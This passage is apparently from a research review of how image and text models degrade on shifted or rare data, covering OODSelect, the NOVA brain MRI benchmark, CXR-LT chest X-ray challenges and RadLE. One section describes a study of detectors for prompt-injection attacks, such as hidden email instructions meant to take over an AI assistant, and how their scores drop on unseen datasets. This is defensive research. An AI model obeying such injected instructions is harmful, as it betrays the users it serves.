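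Random subsets of the same size kept the full set's positive correlation, at 0.84 for 55,000 chest X-rays. The images that models most often got wrong usually gave correlations near zero, so difficulty or wrong labels alone could not explain the main result. Exceptions included a correlation of −0.51 on the 500 hardest images from hospital 5. The images least similar to the reference data, measured by CLIP features, mostly kept a positive correlation, so unfamiliar appearance did not explain the main result either.

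The subsets also had some structure. Salaudeen and colleagues chose a new subset for each size, and the smaller ones overlapped with the larger ones more than chance would predict. The X-ray subset differed from the full set in sex, race and some clinical labels. For example, one label for conditions of the lung's lining applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. The share of scans without an abnormal finding was almost the same, at 39% of the subset and 38% of the full set, so the result isn't just due to the better models favouring one of the two answers.

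These checks answer the objection only in part. The final correlation uses new models but the same images that the search selected, so the study doesn't establish that the trend would continue on new patients of the same kind. Most of the datasets also lack the records needed to say what the selected images have in common. The researchers had AI models describe the differences, but the results were unreliable, and one suggestion for VLCS, a dataset of everyday photographs, was "x-ray or radiographic".

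The objection is right that any mixture of images with upward and downward trends will contain a subset with a downward trend. But if every image had an upward trend, no search would find a subset with a downward trend among new models. The study is therefore good evidence that images differ in which models handle them well, and that a pooled trend can hide this. It is weaker evidence that shortcuts are the cause or that the subsets match types a doctor would recognise. The NeurIPS abstract has the more careful wording that accuracy on the line "can be an artifact" of pooling, while another version has "is often an artifact".

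Vision-language models, used zero-shot, did not follow the downward trend. On the selected subsets, their weakest correlations ranged from 0.62 for VLCS to 1.00 for Camelyon. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, which weakens it as evidence for broad pre-training. The reference data and the shifted data may have been equally new to these models, or the models may have trained on both. OODSelect also chose the subsets to expose weaknesses in models trained on the reference data, and vision-language models may be weak on other examples.

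### Other evidence on accuracy on the line

Two years earlier, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found downward trends without searching for special images. They took ten networks pre-trained on Camelyon slides and retrained the last layer of each many times, with different random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. They also used a method that forces the retrained layers to rely on different features. For a given network, accuracy on slides from the new hospital often rose with reference accuracy up to a point and then fell.

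Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse trends because of the models they compared. When they kept only the models with ten passes of training and put all ten networks in one plot, these trends disappeared. Pooling models can therefore hide a trade-off, just as pooling images can. They found inverse trends on four of five further datasets, including one in which models sort research abstracts from a different period by subject. Another was Waterbirds, an artificial dataset whose makers deliberately reversed the link between birds and backgrounds in the test. They say it is hard to estimate how common inverse trends are.

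They suggest that the size of the shift explains much of the disagreement. If the new data differ only mildly from the reference data, as with ImageNet and ImageNetV2, most of the patterns a model has learned still hold, and accuracy on the two datasets rises together. With a larger shift, more of these patterns become misleading. This fits the near-perfect line Taori and colleagues found on ImageNetV2, but it also means the line is a poor guide to how models behave on very unfamiliar inputs.

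In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, and find that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked still show accuracy on the line, so they call these datasets misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections of such tests.

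OODSelect found harmful subsets in datasets from the same two collections. The findings are compatible, because a test can contain cases where a shortcut does harm and still have too few of them to change the overall trend. Benchmarks without accuracy on the line would help show which methods resist shortcuts. But if researchers kept only those benchmarks, they couldn't use them to estimate how often shortcuts do harm in practice, because they would have chosen them for that harm.

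### A measured case: detecting malicious prompts

Language models need protection from malicious prompts, such as instructions hidden in an email that are meant to take control of an AI assistant. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much the score of a detector for such prompts depends on having trained on the same sources as the test prompts. The workshop paper, by an employee of the security company Zenity, combines 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Its main detector is a simple classifier that reads the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with broad pre-training.

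In the usual test, the detector trains on some prompts from each dataset and classifies other prompts from the same datasets. Fomin also ran a leave-one-dataset-out test, training the detector on all the datasets but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for every dataset. Fomin counted two closely related datasets as one, which left 17 datasets.

The detector's AUROC was 99.6% in ordinary cross-validation on the full collection of datasets, but 91.2% when the whole dataset was new. It ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one in 0.4% of pairs in cross-validation and 8.8% with a new dataset, 22 times as often. Its AUROC on held-out prompts from familiar datasets was 99.7%, but that figure covers only the six datasets with official test sets, so cross-validation is the fairer comparison.

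The gap also appeared with other language models. AUROC fell from 99.9% to 92.0% with Gemma-3-27B and from 99.8% to 82.9% with Qwen-3.5-2B. Some of the drop could come from pooling scores from 17 separately trained detectors, which may use different scales. But accuracy on individual datasets fell too, in one case from 94.5% to 69.1%, although the two figures use somewhat different samples of prompts.

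A likely explanation is that the detector learned to recognise datasets. Eleven of the 17 contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so knowing the source of one of their prompts was enough to classify it correctly. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's source with up to 96.6% accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds. Removing 14 features that seemed to act as shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard techniques for improving generalisation failed to close it.

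The results also let us estimate the variation between types from real data. On the six datasets with only malicious prompts, the Llama-based detector caught between 42.8% and 98.9% of the prompts in each dataset when that dataset was new to it. The average was 73% and the standard deviation about 21 points, close to the values in the illustration with 900 images. If we treat the six datasets as a random sample of attack types, the standard error of that average is about 9 points. The usual formula, which treats the roughly 23,000 prompts as independent samples, would give 0.3 points.

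Even which datasets were hardest depended on the language model. The detector caught 98.9% of the attacks in one dataset with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

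## Brain MRI: the same models on common and rare disease

Researchers have tested some of the same models on scans of both common and rare brain diseases, using NOVA for the rare cases. Models did badly on NOVA from the start, and other groups have since published comparisons that help show whether rarity was the reason.

### What NOVA contains

Bercea and colleagues took cases from the neuroradiology section of Eurorad, a peer-reviewed teaching archive. For licensing reasons they kept only cases published after 6 July 2015, and they removed CT scans, spine images and photographs by hand. This left 906 images with 281 diagnoses, including tumours and inflammatory, congenital, metabolic, vascular and neurodegenerative diseases. The images vary in viewing direction and type of MRI scan.

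Eight neuroradiology residents, doctors in specialist training, drew boxes around the abnormalities. Two residents marked each case independently after reading its full clinical description. They still disagreed on 247 cases, which a senior neuroradiologist settled. The finished set has 1,068 boxes.

NOVA has three tasks. In the first, the model draws boxes around anything abnormal. In the second, it describes the image. In the third, it names the disease from the patient's history and an expert's description of the image. Its answer is free text, so GPT-4o judges whether it matches the correct diagnosis.

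Each image is a single two-dimensional slice, whereas a radiologist normally looks through the whole brain and compares several kinds of scan. The doctor who submitted the case presumably picked a slice that shows the problem, so the model doesn't have to search for it. But the model doesn't see evidence from the other slices that might settle the diagnosis. Bercea and colleagues chose slices because most standard computer vision software has limited support for 3D scans.

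NOVA is a poor test of false alarms in healthy people. Its cases all come from a clinical teaching archive, and the preprint scores models on telling normal images from abnormal ones without reporting how many are normal, which makes the scores hard to interpret. They are very low, with an F1 (a combination of precision and recall) of 2.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. If every image counted as abnormal, that F1 would mean the model called only about 1% of them abnormal, which is hard to believe because it drew 1,078 boxes on them in the first task.

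### The first results

The models did badly at locating abnormalities:

| Model | mAP@0.3 | mAP@0.5 | Abnormalities found (of 1,068) | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 7.4 | 227 | 899 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 25.0 | 15.1 | 338 | 1,163 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.7 | 24.5 | 406 | 672 |

The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, found 38% of the abnormalities, and 62% of its boxes were wrong. In one case it marked a normal eye socket as a lesion.

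The models' descriptions were vague. The experts used 1,527 different words in their captions, while each model used between 437 and 647. The best F1 for clinical terms was 19.8%, though this measure requires an exact match and so counts a correct synonym as a mistake.

GPT-4o had the highest diagnostic accuracy, at 24.2% for Top-1 and 38.4% for Top-5. The other two models were within about three percentage points on both measures. The models' answers covered only 26% to 32% of the different diseases in the cases, which Bercea and colleagues attribute to overuse of the dominant diagnoses.

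They also measure this narrowing with Shannon entropy, which is higher when the answers are more varied. They report 8.68 bits for the correct diagnoses and between 7.26 and 7.71 for the models. However, entropy can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of labels, which is 8.13 bits for 281 diagnoses. An entropy of 8.68 bits would need at least 410 different labels. The calculation may have treated different wordings of a diagnosis as separate labels. If so, the coverage figures may be too low, because a model could name the right disease in other words. The narrowing is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

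### Comparisons with photographs and doctors

The preprint compares these results with RefCOCO, a test on everyday photographs, where large vision-language models score 73% to 92%, against about 8% to 28% on NOVA. But RefCOCO gives the model a description of one object to find, such as a woman in a red coat. NOVA gives no such description, and the edges of an abnormality are often unclear, so we should expect a large drop even if every disease in NOVA were common.

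In the final version of the paper, Bercea and colleagues compare the models with resident radiologists on the other two tasks and report gaps of about 40% in description and 20% in diagnostic reasoning. *Learning to Reason About Rare Diseases through Retrieval-Augmented Agents* (2025) also reports the residents' scores, with Top-1 accuracy of 48% to 52% and Top-5 accuracy of 68% to 76%. These figures come from only 25 cases, so each case changes a score by four percentage points, and the standard error of a score near 50% is about 10 points.

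This is a more relevant comparison than the one with photographs, but residents might also beat the models on ordinary strokes and tumours.

### The same models on common diseases

A closer comparison comes from Li and colleagues, who developed BrReMark, a model with 7 billion parameters. It marks a suspicious region, looks again at the marked image and then gives a diagnosis. They tested it and nine other models on NOVA and on their own benchmark of tumours, strokes and healthy brains. The table shows five of the ten:

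| Model | Common, mAP@0.3 | NOVA, mAP@0.3 | Common, mAP@0.5 | NOVA, mAP@0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.2 | 37.0 | 25.6 | 21.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 21.2 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.5 | 21.2 | 3.7 | 9.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-V-7B | 14.1 | 15.1 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| BrReMark | 64.9 | 33.1 | 37.5 | 13.3 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 18 points lower on NOVA than on the other set at the looser threshold, but only 4 points lower at the stricter one. Six of the nine models other than BrReMark score higher on NOVA at both thresholds. Most of these six score so low on both sets that their scores had little room to fall, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores nearly twice as high on NOVA at the looser threshold.

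The two sets also differ in ways unrelated to rarity. For the common diseases, the researchers chose the slice where the abnormality was largest, which should make it easier to find. On NOVA, the models received the patient's history as well as the image, which should make that task easier.

The paper also seems to calculate mAP@0.3 differently from Bercea and colleagues. For several models, including BrReMark, its mAP@0.3 exactly equals the share of abnormalities found. In the original NOVA results, the figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B match the share of each model's boxes that were correct. It is therefore safer to compare models within one paper than between papers.

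BrReMark's own results are more informative because they show the effect of training on common diseases. Li and colleagues started from Lingshu-7B, which scored about 5 on both sets at the looser threshold. They trained it on other scans from the same collections of tumours, strokes and healthy brains, along with artificial scans made by inserting lesions into healthy anatomy. Its score for locating abnormalities rose by 60 points on the common diseases and by 28 on NOVA. Its diagnostic accuracy rose from 35.4% to 45.3% on the common diseases but went from 11.1% to 10.4% on NOVA. Testing only on tumours and strokes would have overstated the model's improvement in locating rare abnormalities and missed its lack of improvement in diagnosing rare diseases.

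Some other models also do much better at diagnosing the common diseases than the rare ones. LLaVA-v1.5-13B, for example, scored 35.6% on the common diseases but 6.7% on NOVA. It scored only 9.3 at locating the common abnormalities, so it may have got many diagnoses right by guessing a frequent one. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did better on NOVA, scoring 20.4% compared with 10.7% on the common diseases, possibly because the patient histories helped it.

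*Dynamic Decision Learning*, by a different group, compares NOVA with a public collection of three types of tumour. Li and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and found lower scores on NOVA every time:

| Parameters | Tumours, mAP@0.25 | NOVA, mAP@0.25 | Tumours, mAP@0.5 | NOVA, mAP@0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 41.8 | 22.1 | 37.0 | 8.8 |
| 7 billion | 34.8 | 28.6 | 28.9 | 13.5 |
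| 32 billion | 49.6 | 40.6 | 36.7 | 20.8 |
| 72 billion | 57.1 | 41.1 | 48.8 | 24.5 |

At an IoU of 0.5, the largest model scores 24 points lower on NOVA than on common diseases here, but only 4 points lower in the BrReMark paper. Its NOVA scores in the two papers are similar, at 24.5 and 21.3, so most of the disagreement comes from the common diseases, where it scores 48.8 on one collection and 25.6 on the other. The choice of common collection can therefore change a model's score about as much as the move from common to rare diseases. Together, the studies make it likely that large models are worse at locating abnormalities in NOVA than in common diseases, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much worse, or of how much is due to rarity.

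The same paper tries to improve the scores without retraining the models. First, another language model rewrites the instructions repeatedly and keeps the versions that work best on 100 development cases. The vision-language model then looks at the original image and seven slightly rotated, resized or flipped copies. Each box gets a reliability score

σ = 0.6 × (1 + k)/8 + 0.4 × m

where k is the number of copies in which the box reappears and m is its average overlap with the matching boxes. A box that reappears in five copies with an average overlap of 0.8 scores 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.77.

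With this method, the largest model's score at an IoU of 0.5 rose from 24.5 to 30.1 on NOVA and from 48.8 to 57.2 on the tumours, so the gap between the two grew slightly. On NOVA, the reliability score correlated fairly well with the accuracy of the boxes for the largest model (0.54), but hardly at all for the smallest (0.10). Even for the largest model, the reliability score averaged 0.68 when the average overlap with the correct box was only 0.36. A model can make the same mistake on every copy of an image, so consistency alone is not a reliable way to detect unfamiliar diseases.

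Bercea and colleagues intended NOVA only for evaluation, but the 100 development cases came from it. Many of the remaining 806 cases probably share a diagnosis with one of those 100, although the instructions are too general for the model to learn each disease from them.

### Common and rare diagnoses within NOVA

Comparing cases within NOVA avoids some of the differences between collections. *GAZE* does this for Gemini 3 Flash, counting a diagnosis as rare if it has at most three cases in the benchmark and as common if it has at least ten. Because the cases come from a teaching archive, these counts are only a rough guide to how rare a disease is among patients.

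GAZE lets a vision-language model examine an image over up to ten rounds. The model can zoom in, adjust the contrast or compare the left and right halves of the brain. It can also search PubMed for medical papers and the public Open-i collection for similar images. It can stop after any round.

Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.2 mAP@0.3 with all the tools, compared with 23.9 when it answered in one step. It scored 46.8 with only the viewing tools and 26.6 with only search. Extra rounds of reasoning without tools gave no significant improvement. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 57.6 with all the tools. GAZE ran these tests in March and April 2026, so they don't show what newer models can do.

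The following table shows the share of cases in which Gemini 3 Flash's box overlapped the correct one with an IoU above 0.3:

| Diagnoses | One step | All tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare (at most 3 cases) | 17% | 58% | 41 points |
| Common (at least 10 cases) | 25% | 68% | 43 points |

With tools, performance rose from 17% to 58% on rare diseases and from 25% to 68% on common ones. Rare diseases gained slightly less in percentage points, and the gap grew from 8 points to 10. *GAZE* nevertheless concludes that tools help rare diseases disproportionately, because their relative increase was larger.

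The starting figures are also too low. In the one-step test, 308 of the 906 runs failed because of problems with the model's provider, and the table counts them as misses. With all the tools, only 13 runs failed. If failures were equally likely for rare and common diagnoses, the one-step rates among completed runs would be about 26% and 38%, and the rates with tools about 59% and 69%. The gap would narrow slightly, from 12 points to 10. With or without this correction, the tools helped both groups a great deal and left most of the gap in place.

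Ten points is much less than the drop from common tumours to NOVA in *Dynamic Decision Learning*. This could be because the "common" diagnoses in NOVA are also fairly unusual, or because much of the drop between collections is unrelated to rarity.

Searching the literature can make a model better at diagnosis but worse at locating the abnormality. When Qwen3.5-122B-A10B could search, its Top-1 diagnostic accuracy rose from 20.4% to 23.3%, but its localisation score (mAP@0.3) fell from 39.1 to 20.9. In one case of MELAS, an inherited disease that causes stroke-like episodes, the model wrongly diagnosed a brain tumour but drew a good bounding box, with an IoU of 0.68. After reading about MELAS, it corrected the diagnosis but moved the box to a region emphasised in the papers, and the IoU fell to 0.05. Search did not reduce localisation accuracy in the other two models tested this way.

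### Whether the models had seen the cases

Newer models may have trained on NOVA itself as well as the Eurorad cases, since NOVA and its answers have been public since 2025. *GAZE* acknowledges it can't rule this out.

Contamination is a poor explanation for GAZE's main result, though. If Gemini 3 Flash had memorised where the abnormalities were, we would expect it to do well without tools, but it scored below 30. Memorised cases could have helped more with diagnosis, where its Top-1 accuracy was already 32.2% in one step and rose to only 34.9% with all the tools.

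Contamination of NOVA would raise models' scores on it, so it cannot explain why they score lower on NOVA than on common diseases. But the collections of common diseases are also public, and if models saw more of those images in training, that could account for part of the gap.

### Diagnosis scores under different protocols

In three papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash diagnosed the NOVA cases from the expert's description of the image, with very different results:

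| Source | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bercea and colleagues | 22.1% | 37.4% |
| *GAZE* | 33.4% | 44.0% |
| *Learning to Reason About Rare Diseases through Retrieval-Augmented Agents* | 45.6% | 66.2% |

All three papers test the same model family on the same cases, and none of these scores involves searching for information. The papers use different instructions, and the third also has GPT-4o reword the descriptions and standardise the names of the predicted diseases. GPT-4o judges the answers in all three, but small differences in how it does so could make the marking more or less strict. *GAZE* did not measure how well its judge agrees with human experts. No one has yet tested which of these differences matters most.

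Gemini 2.0 Flash's Top-1 accuracy in *GAZE* was only 16.9% when it worked from the image and the patient's history, about half its score with the expert's description. Much of the difficulty is therefore in reading the scan.

The third paper introduces RADAR, a system that looks up rare diseases before giving a diagnosis. One language model suggests ten possible diseases from the description and history. A second component writes questions about the case and searches Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, for articles and similar cases. It splits these texts into short passages and answers each question using the five most relevant. A final model uses these answers to choose one main diagnosis and four alternatives.

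This raised GPT-4o's Top-1 accuracy from 49.9% to 54.4% and its Top-5 accuracy from 68.1% to 75.1%. Qwen3-32B's Top-1 accuracy rose more, from 35.2% to 43.2%. GPT-4o's Top-1 accuracy did not improve when several copies of it discussed the case without looking anything up, so the gain probably comes from the retrieved material. A system like this can partly make up for a model's poor memory of rare diseases if someone has written about the disease and the description of the scan is accurate.

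*GAZE* describes RADAR's improvement for GPT-4o as a rise from 24.2% to 54.4%, but the first figure comes from Bercea and colleagues, who used a different protocol. Within the RADAR study, adding retrieval raised accuracy by only 4.5 points. The other 26 or so points are the difference between the two studies' results for GPT-4o without retrieval. The protocol also affects the comparison with doctors. Under the original protocol, GPT-4o's Top-1 accuracy was about half that of the residents, but in the RADAR paper it matched them even without retrieval.

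### Showing the model healthy brains

A model may also fail because it has no healthy brain scan to compare with the patient's. *Wasserstein-Aligned Localisation for VLM-Based Distributional OOD Detection in Medical Imaging* (Kainz, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method called WALDO, which places the patient's scan next to a healthy one and asks the model to draw boxes around the differences. It repeats this with five healthy scans and combines the boxes.

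The healthy scans must be reasonably similar to the patient's. WALDO divides each image into small patches and uses a separate image model to turn each patch into a list of numbers. To compare two images, it projects these lists onto a random line, so that each patch becomes a single number, and sorts the numbers for each image. The squared distance along that line is

W² = (1/T) Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where T is the number of patches, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the i-th smallest numbers for the two images. If one image has the values 1, 3 and 5 and the other has 2, 3 and 7, for example, W² is (1 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 1.7. WALDO combines the results from 100 random lines and gives more weight to patches with more texture. It then picks healthy scans that are neither the most nor the least similar to the patient's. According to Kainz and colleagues, a very close match makes the abnormality hard to notice, while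 a poor match makes normal anatomy look abnormal.

The results were mixed. The table gives mAP@0.3 on NOVA, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Without healthy scans | With WALDO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 36.4 (33.3–39.4) | 43.5 (40.4–46.7) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.1 (15.6–20.6) | 38.0 (24.0–52.0) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 20.4 (17.7–23.0) | 32.0 (20.0–46.0) |
| GPT-4o | 19.0 (8.0–30.0) | 32.0 (20.0–44.0) |
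| Qwen3-VL-235B | 36.3 (33.3–39.5) | 31.8 (28.7–34.9) |

According to the table's heading, the tests used the whole benchmark, but some of the intervals are far too wide for that. An interval of 20 to 44 around a score of 32 is about what we would expect from 50 images. The large gains for the three models in the middle of the table are therefore very uncertain. The 7-point gain for Qwen2.5-VL-72B is more reliable, but some of it may come from tuning to the test, because the best settings for WALDO were determined on NOVA itself.

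Randomly chosen healthy scans did not help Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 35.8 with them. Qwen3-VL-235B did worse even with carefully chosen ones. So a healthy comparison can help some models, but the lack of one doesn't fully explain the models' failures. Lesions covering less than 5% of the image accounted for 35% of WALDO's errors, and diffuse disease without clear edges accounted for another 28%. Both would be hard to locate even if the disease were common.

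### Detectors trained only on healthy scans

An older approach trains a detector only on scans of healthy brains, typically to reconstruct them. Given a scan with an abnormality, the detector should produce a healthy version of the same brain, and the difference between the two images shows where the abnormality is. In principle, this approach should work as well for rare diseases as for common ones.

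The usual tests can't show whether it does. *BMAD* (2023), a set of benchmarks for medical anomaly detection, takes all its brain images from BraTS, so the only brain disease it covers is tumours. The detectors train on 7,500 slices without a visible tumour, and half of the 3,715 test samples are normal. Even the normal slices come from patients with a tumour elsewhere in the brain, so the detectors may learn to treat some effects of the disease, such as displaced tissue, as normal.

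Testing on a few diseases may also have favoured the wrong methods. The usual targets, multiple sclerosis lesions and tumours, tend to appear bright in FLAIR scans, the type of MRI researchers mostly used. *Denoising Diffusion Models for Anomaly Localization in Medical Images* reports that methods that produced blurry reconstructions were better at locating abnormalities. This makes sense, because blurring removes a small bright spot whether or not the detector has learned what a healthy brain looks like. The same detector could easily miss a disease that changes the shape of a structure without making it brighter.

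The review therefore recommends measuring how well a detector has learned normal anatomy, as well as how well it finds abnormalities. *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection in brain imaging*, a 2025 article in *Nature Communications* by Bercea and other researchers, is on the same subject. NOVA could help test whether learning healthy anatomy better improves detection of rare diseases. However, the baselines in its preprint are all general vision-language models, so the preprint does not show whether detectors trained on healthy brains do any better on NOVA's 281 diseases.

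## Rare conditions in other medical imaging and in text diagnosis

Chest X-rays allow a cleaner comparison of common and rare conditions than the brain scans in NOVA, because one hospital's collection can include both. Researchers can then score the same model on every condition using the same kind of image and measure. Tests of diagnosis from text often include only rare diseases, so a good score does not show that a model handles rare diseases as well as common ones.

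### Chest X-rays by label frequency

CXR-LT is a series of public competitions in which teams train models to label chest X-rays with a long-tailed set of labels. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) describes the second edition. Teams trained their models on 258,871 images, using 40 labels such as fractures and fluid around the lungs. The organisers tested the models on 78,946 images of other patients from the same medical centre.

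Lin and colleagues then grouped the labels by the share of training images that had each label. The table gives the mean average precision (mAP) of the four best teams. Here mAP is calculated as it is for boxes, except that the model ranks whole images by how likely they are to show a finding.

| Team | All labels | Over 10% of images | 1% to 10% | Under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28.1 | 56.7 | 26.3 | 13.6 |
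| B | 27.9 | 56.9 | 26.0 | 13.3 |
| C | 27.7 | 57.0 | 25.3 | 13.6 |
| D | 27.7 | 56.8 | 26.4 | 12.5 |

Every team scored more than four times as high on the most common labels as on the rarest. But this gap exaggerates how much worse the models are at recognising rare findings, because average precision falls as a finding becomes rarer even if the model recognises it equally well. Suppose a model flags 80% of the images that show a finding and 10% of those that don't. Two-thirds of its flags are correct when 20% of all images show the finding, but only about 4% are correct when 0.5% do.

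A model that ranks images at random has an average precision roughly equal to the share of images with the finding. Team A scored more than 13 times this chance level on the rarest labels, but less than 6 times on the most common ones. This comparison is also unfair, because no model can score more than 10 times chance on a label that applies to over 10% of images.

AUROC does not depend on how common a finding is, so comparing it across the three groups would show more directly whether models recognise rare findings less well. Lin and colleagues prefer mAP because AUROC can make a model look too good when a label is rare. That choice is sensible for a hospital because radiologists have to check the model's alarms, and most alarms for a rare finding may be false even if the model recognises it as well as a common one.

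The competition also shows how much a pooled score depends on the choice of labels. Team A's model scored 28.1 on all 40 labels but 37.1 on the 26 labels from the previous edition, so its average on the 14 newer labels, which the organisers added as rare findings, must have been about 11. The model would have scored about a third higher if the organisers had kept the old list. Even the new list is short compared with the estimate, cited by Lin and colleagues, of more than 4,500 distinct radiological findings.

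Additional pre-training on chest X-rays brought no visible benefit on the rarest labels. Team A pre-trained its classifiers only on ImageNet and scored 13.6, while Team D added three chest X-ray collections and scored 12.5. This is weak evidence, because the systems differed in many other ways. Team A also used generative models to make 100 artificial images for each rare disease. Lin and colleagues suggest that both these images and giving rare labels more weight in training helped. But Team C weighted rare labels and matched Team A's score on the rarest ones, while Team D also weighted them and came last of the four. To measure the effect of either technique, a team would have to train the same system with and without it.

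Rare labels can also be harder for reasons other than rarity. One of the newer labels is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Doctors usually need a CT scan to diagnose it, so an expert would often miss it on an X-ray too. Software extracted the labels from written reports, and some are less reliable than others. When annotators checked 406 reports by hand, they agreed with 80% of the software's labels for fluid around the lungs but only 16% of its labels for lung lesions.

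### Findings without training labels

The organisers also withheld the labels of some findings from training. In 2024, the winning team scored an mAP of 12.9 and an AUROC of 74.1% on five such findings. The organisers call this task zero-shot, but the teams knew the names of the five findings. The winning team had ChatGPT write descriptions of them and searched radiology reports for examples, which gave its system a few cases to learn from.

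Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, report a newer version with 30 labelled findings and six withheld ones. The same team won both parts:

| Measure | 30 labelled findings | 6 withheld findings |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's mAP | 58.5 | 43.2 |
| mAP of teams close to chance | about 6 | about 17 |
| Winner's AUROC | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| Winner's F1 | 35.2% | 11.8% |

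The mAP figures make the gap look smaller than it is. Every image in the second part shows at least one of the six withheld findings, so random guessing gives an mAP of about 17. AUROC is easier to compare. By that measure, the winner ranked an image without a finding above one with it in about 7% of pairs for the labelled findings and 19% for the withheld ones.

This is only partly a comparison of common and rare conditions, because the two parts use different images and a finding without training labels is not necessarily rare. Scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, is fairly common but is one of the six withheld findings. The labelled findings include some unusual ones, such as azygos lobe, a harmless variation in the shape of the right lung.

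Dong and colleagues conclude that large-scale pre-training on images and text "significantly mitigates" the drop in performance. However, they infer that the winner used a model pre-trained this way from its consistent results, and they don't compare it with a model that lacked this pre-training. The results are good evidence that a system can recognise some findings without labelled examples, but they don't show that broad pre-training was the reason.

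A good ranking also doesn't guarantee useful alarms. At the competition's fixed threshold, the winner's F1 on the withheld findings was 11.8%. Three teams whose rankings were no better than chance had an F1 of 23.0%, probably because they flagged nearly every image. A hospital would need to set a separate threshold for each rare finding, which is hard without examples of it.

### Difficult cases and human readers

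Tests of general-purpose models on hard radiology cases often include human readers, but they are less informative about rarity. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, gave 50 difficult X-rays, CT and MRI scans to five models, four board-certified radiologists and four trainees. Each reader named one diagnosis per case, and a partly correct answer earned half a point. The radiologists scored 83% and the trainees 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

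Models improved quickly on this test. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through its API. They had kept the 50 cases private, so the model is unlikely to have trained on them.

Whether Gemini overtook the trainees is less certain. The original paper reports that the trainees scored 45% overall but between 53% and 58% on each of the three types of scan. These figures can't all be right, because an overall average can't be lower than all of its parts. Weighting the three figures by the number of cases gives 56%, about level with Gemini's better result. In any case, a score near 50% on 50 cases has a standard error of about 7 points.

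The cases are difficult, but many are probably not rare. Datta and colleagues included only cases that both radiologists who selected them had encountered in the previous five years. Acute appendicitis, a very common emergency, was one of the cases that Gemini solved and GPT-5 did not. There is no matching set of easy or common cases, so the test can't measure how much a model's performance drops when a case is unusual.

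A second version tests whether models leave a diagnosis to a person when they should. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, this version has 200 cases, and readers rate their confidence in each answer. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists.

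Under this scoring, a model that is right on 120 cases and wrong on 80, always with full confidence, would have an accuracy of 60% but score only 400 points. If it answered "I don't know" on half of the cases it got wrong, its accuracy would stay the same and its score would double to 800. This caution is especially valuable for rare diseases, because a hospital can send an unanswered case to a specialist.

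Some tests also use questions that put models at a disadvantage. *ClinEdge* (2026) contains 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics and radiology, and 11 of them are multiple-choice. Several of the wrong options are answers that AI systems had given when they answered freely. Doctors might find those options easy to reject, so a gap between doctors and models on these questions would partly reflect the choice of wrong options.

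If rare conditions are harder for everyone, a model's lower score on them is not necessarily a special weakness of the model. To separate the two, researchers could compare the model's drop with that of doctors:

excess drop = (m_common − m_rare) − (h_common − h_rare)

Here m is the model's accuracy and h is the doctors' accuracy on the same cases. If the model falls from 80% to 50% and the doctors from 85% to 70%, the model's excess drop is 30 − 15 = 15 percentage points. The first version of RadLE cannot provide this figure because it has only difficult cases, and neither can the comparison with residents on NOVA, because it lacks common diseases. However, the trainees' low scores on RadLE show that cases hard for models can also be hard for doctors.

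### A language model trained on rare diseases

Diagnosis from written records does not require reading a scan. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed RaDaR, a language model with 32 billion parameters. It is unrelated to RADAR, the retrieval system that another group tested on NOVA. Chen and colleagues trained an existing open model on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 artificial ones, then trained it further to prefer reasoning that led to correct diagnoses.

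RaDaR was tested on 12,938 other published cases covering about 3,700 diseases, and an answer counted as correct if the right disease was among five suggestions. When the record stopped before any decisive test, RaDaR's accuracy was 42.5%, compared with 38.4% for gpt-oss-120b, a much larger general model from OpenAI. With more of the record, including decisive evidence, RaDaR's accuracy was 70.3%.

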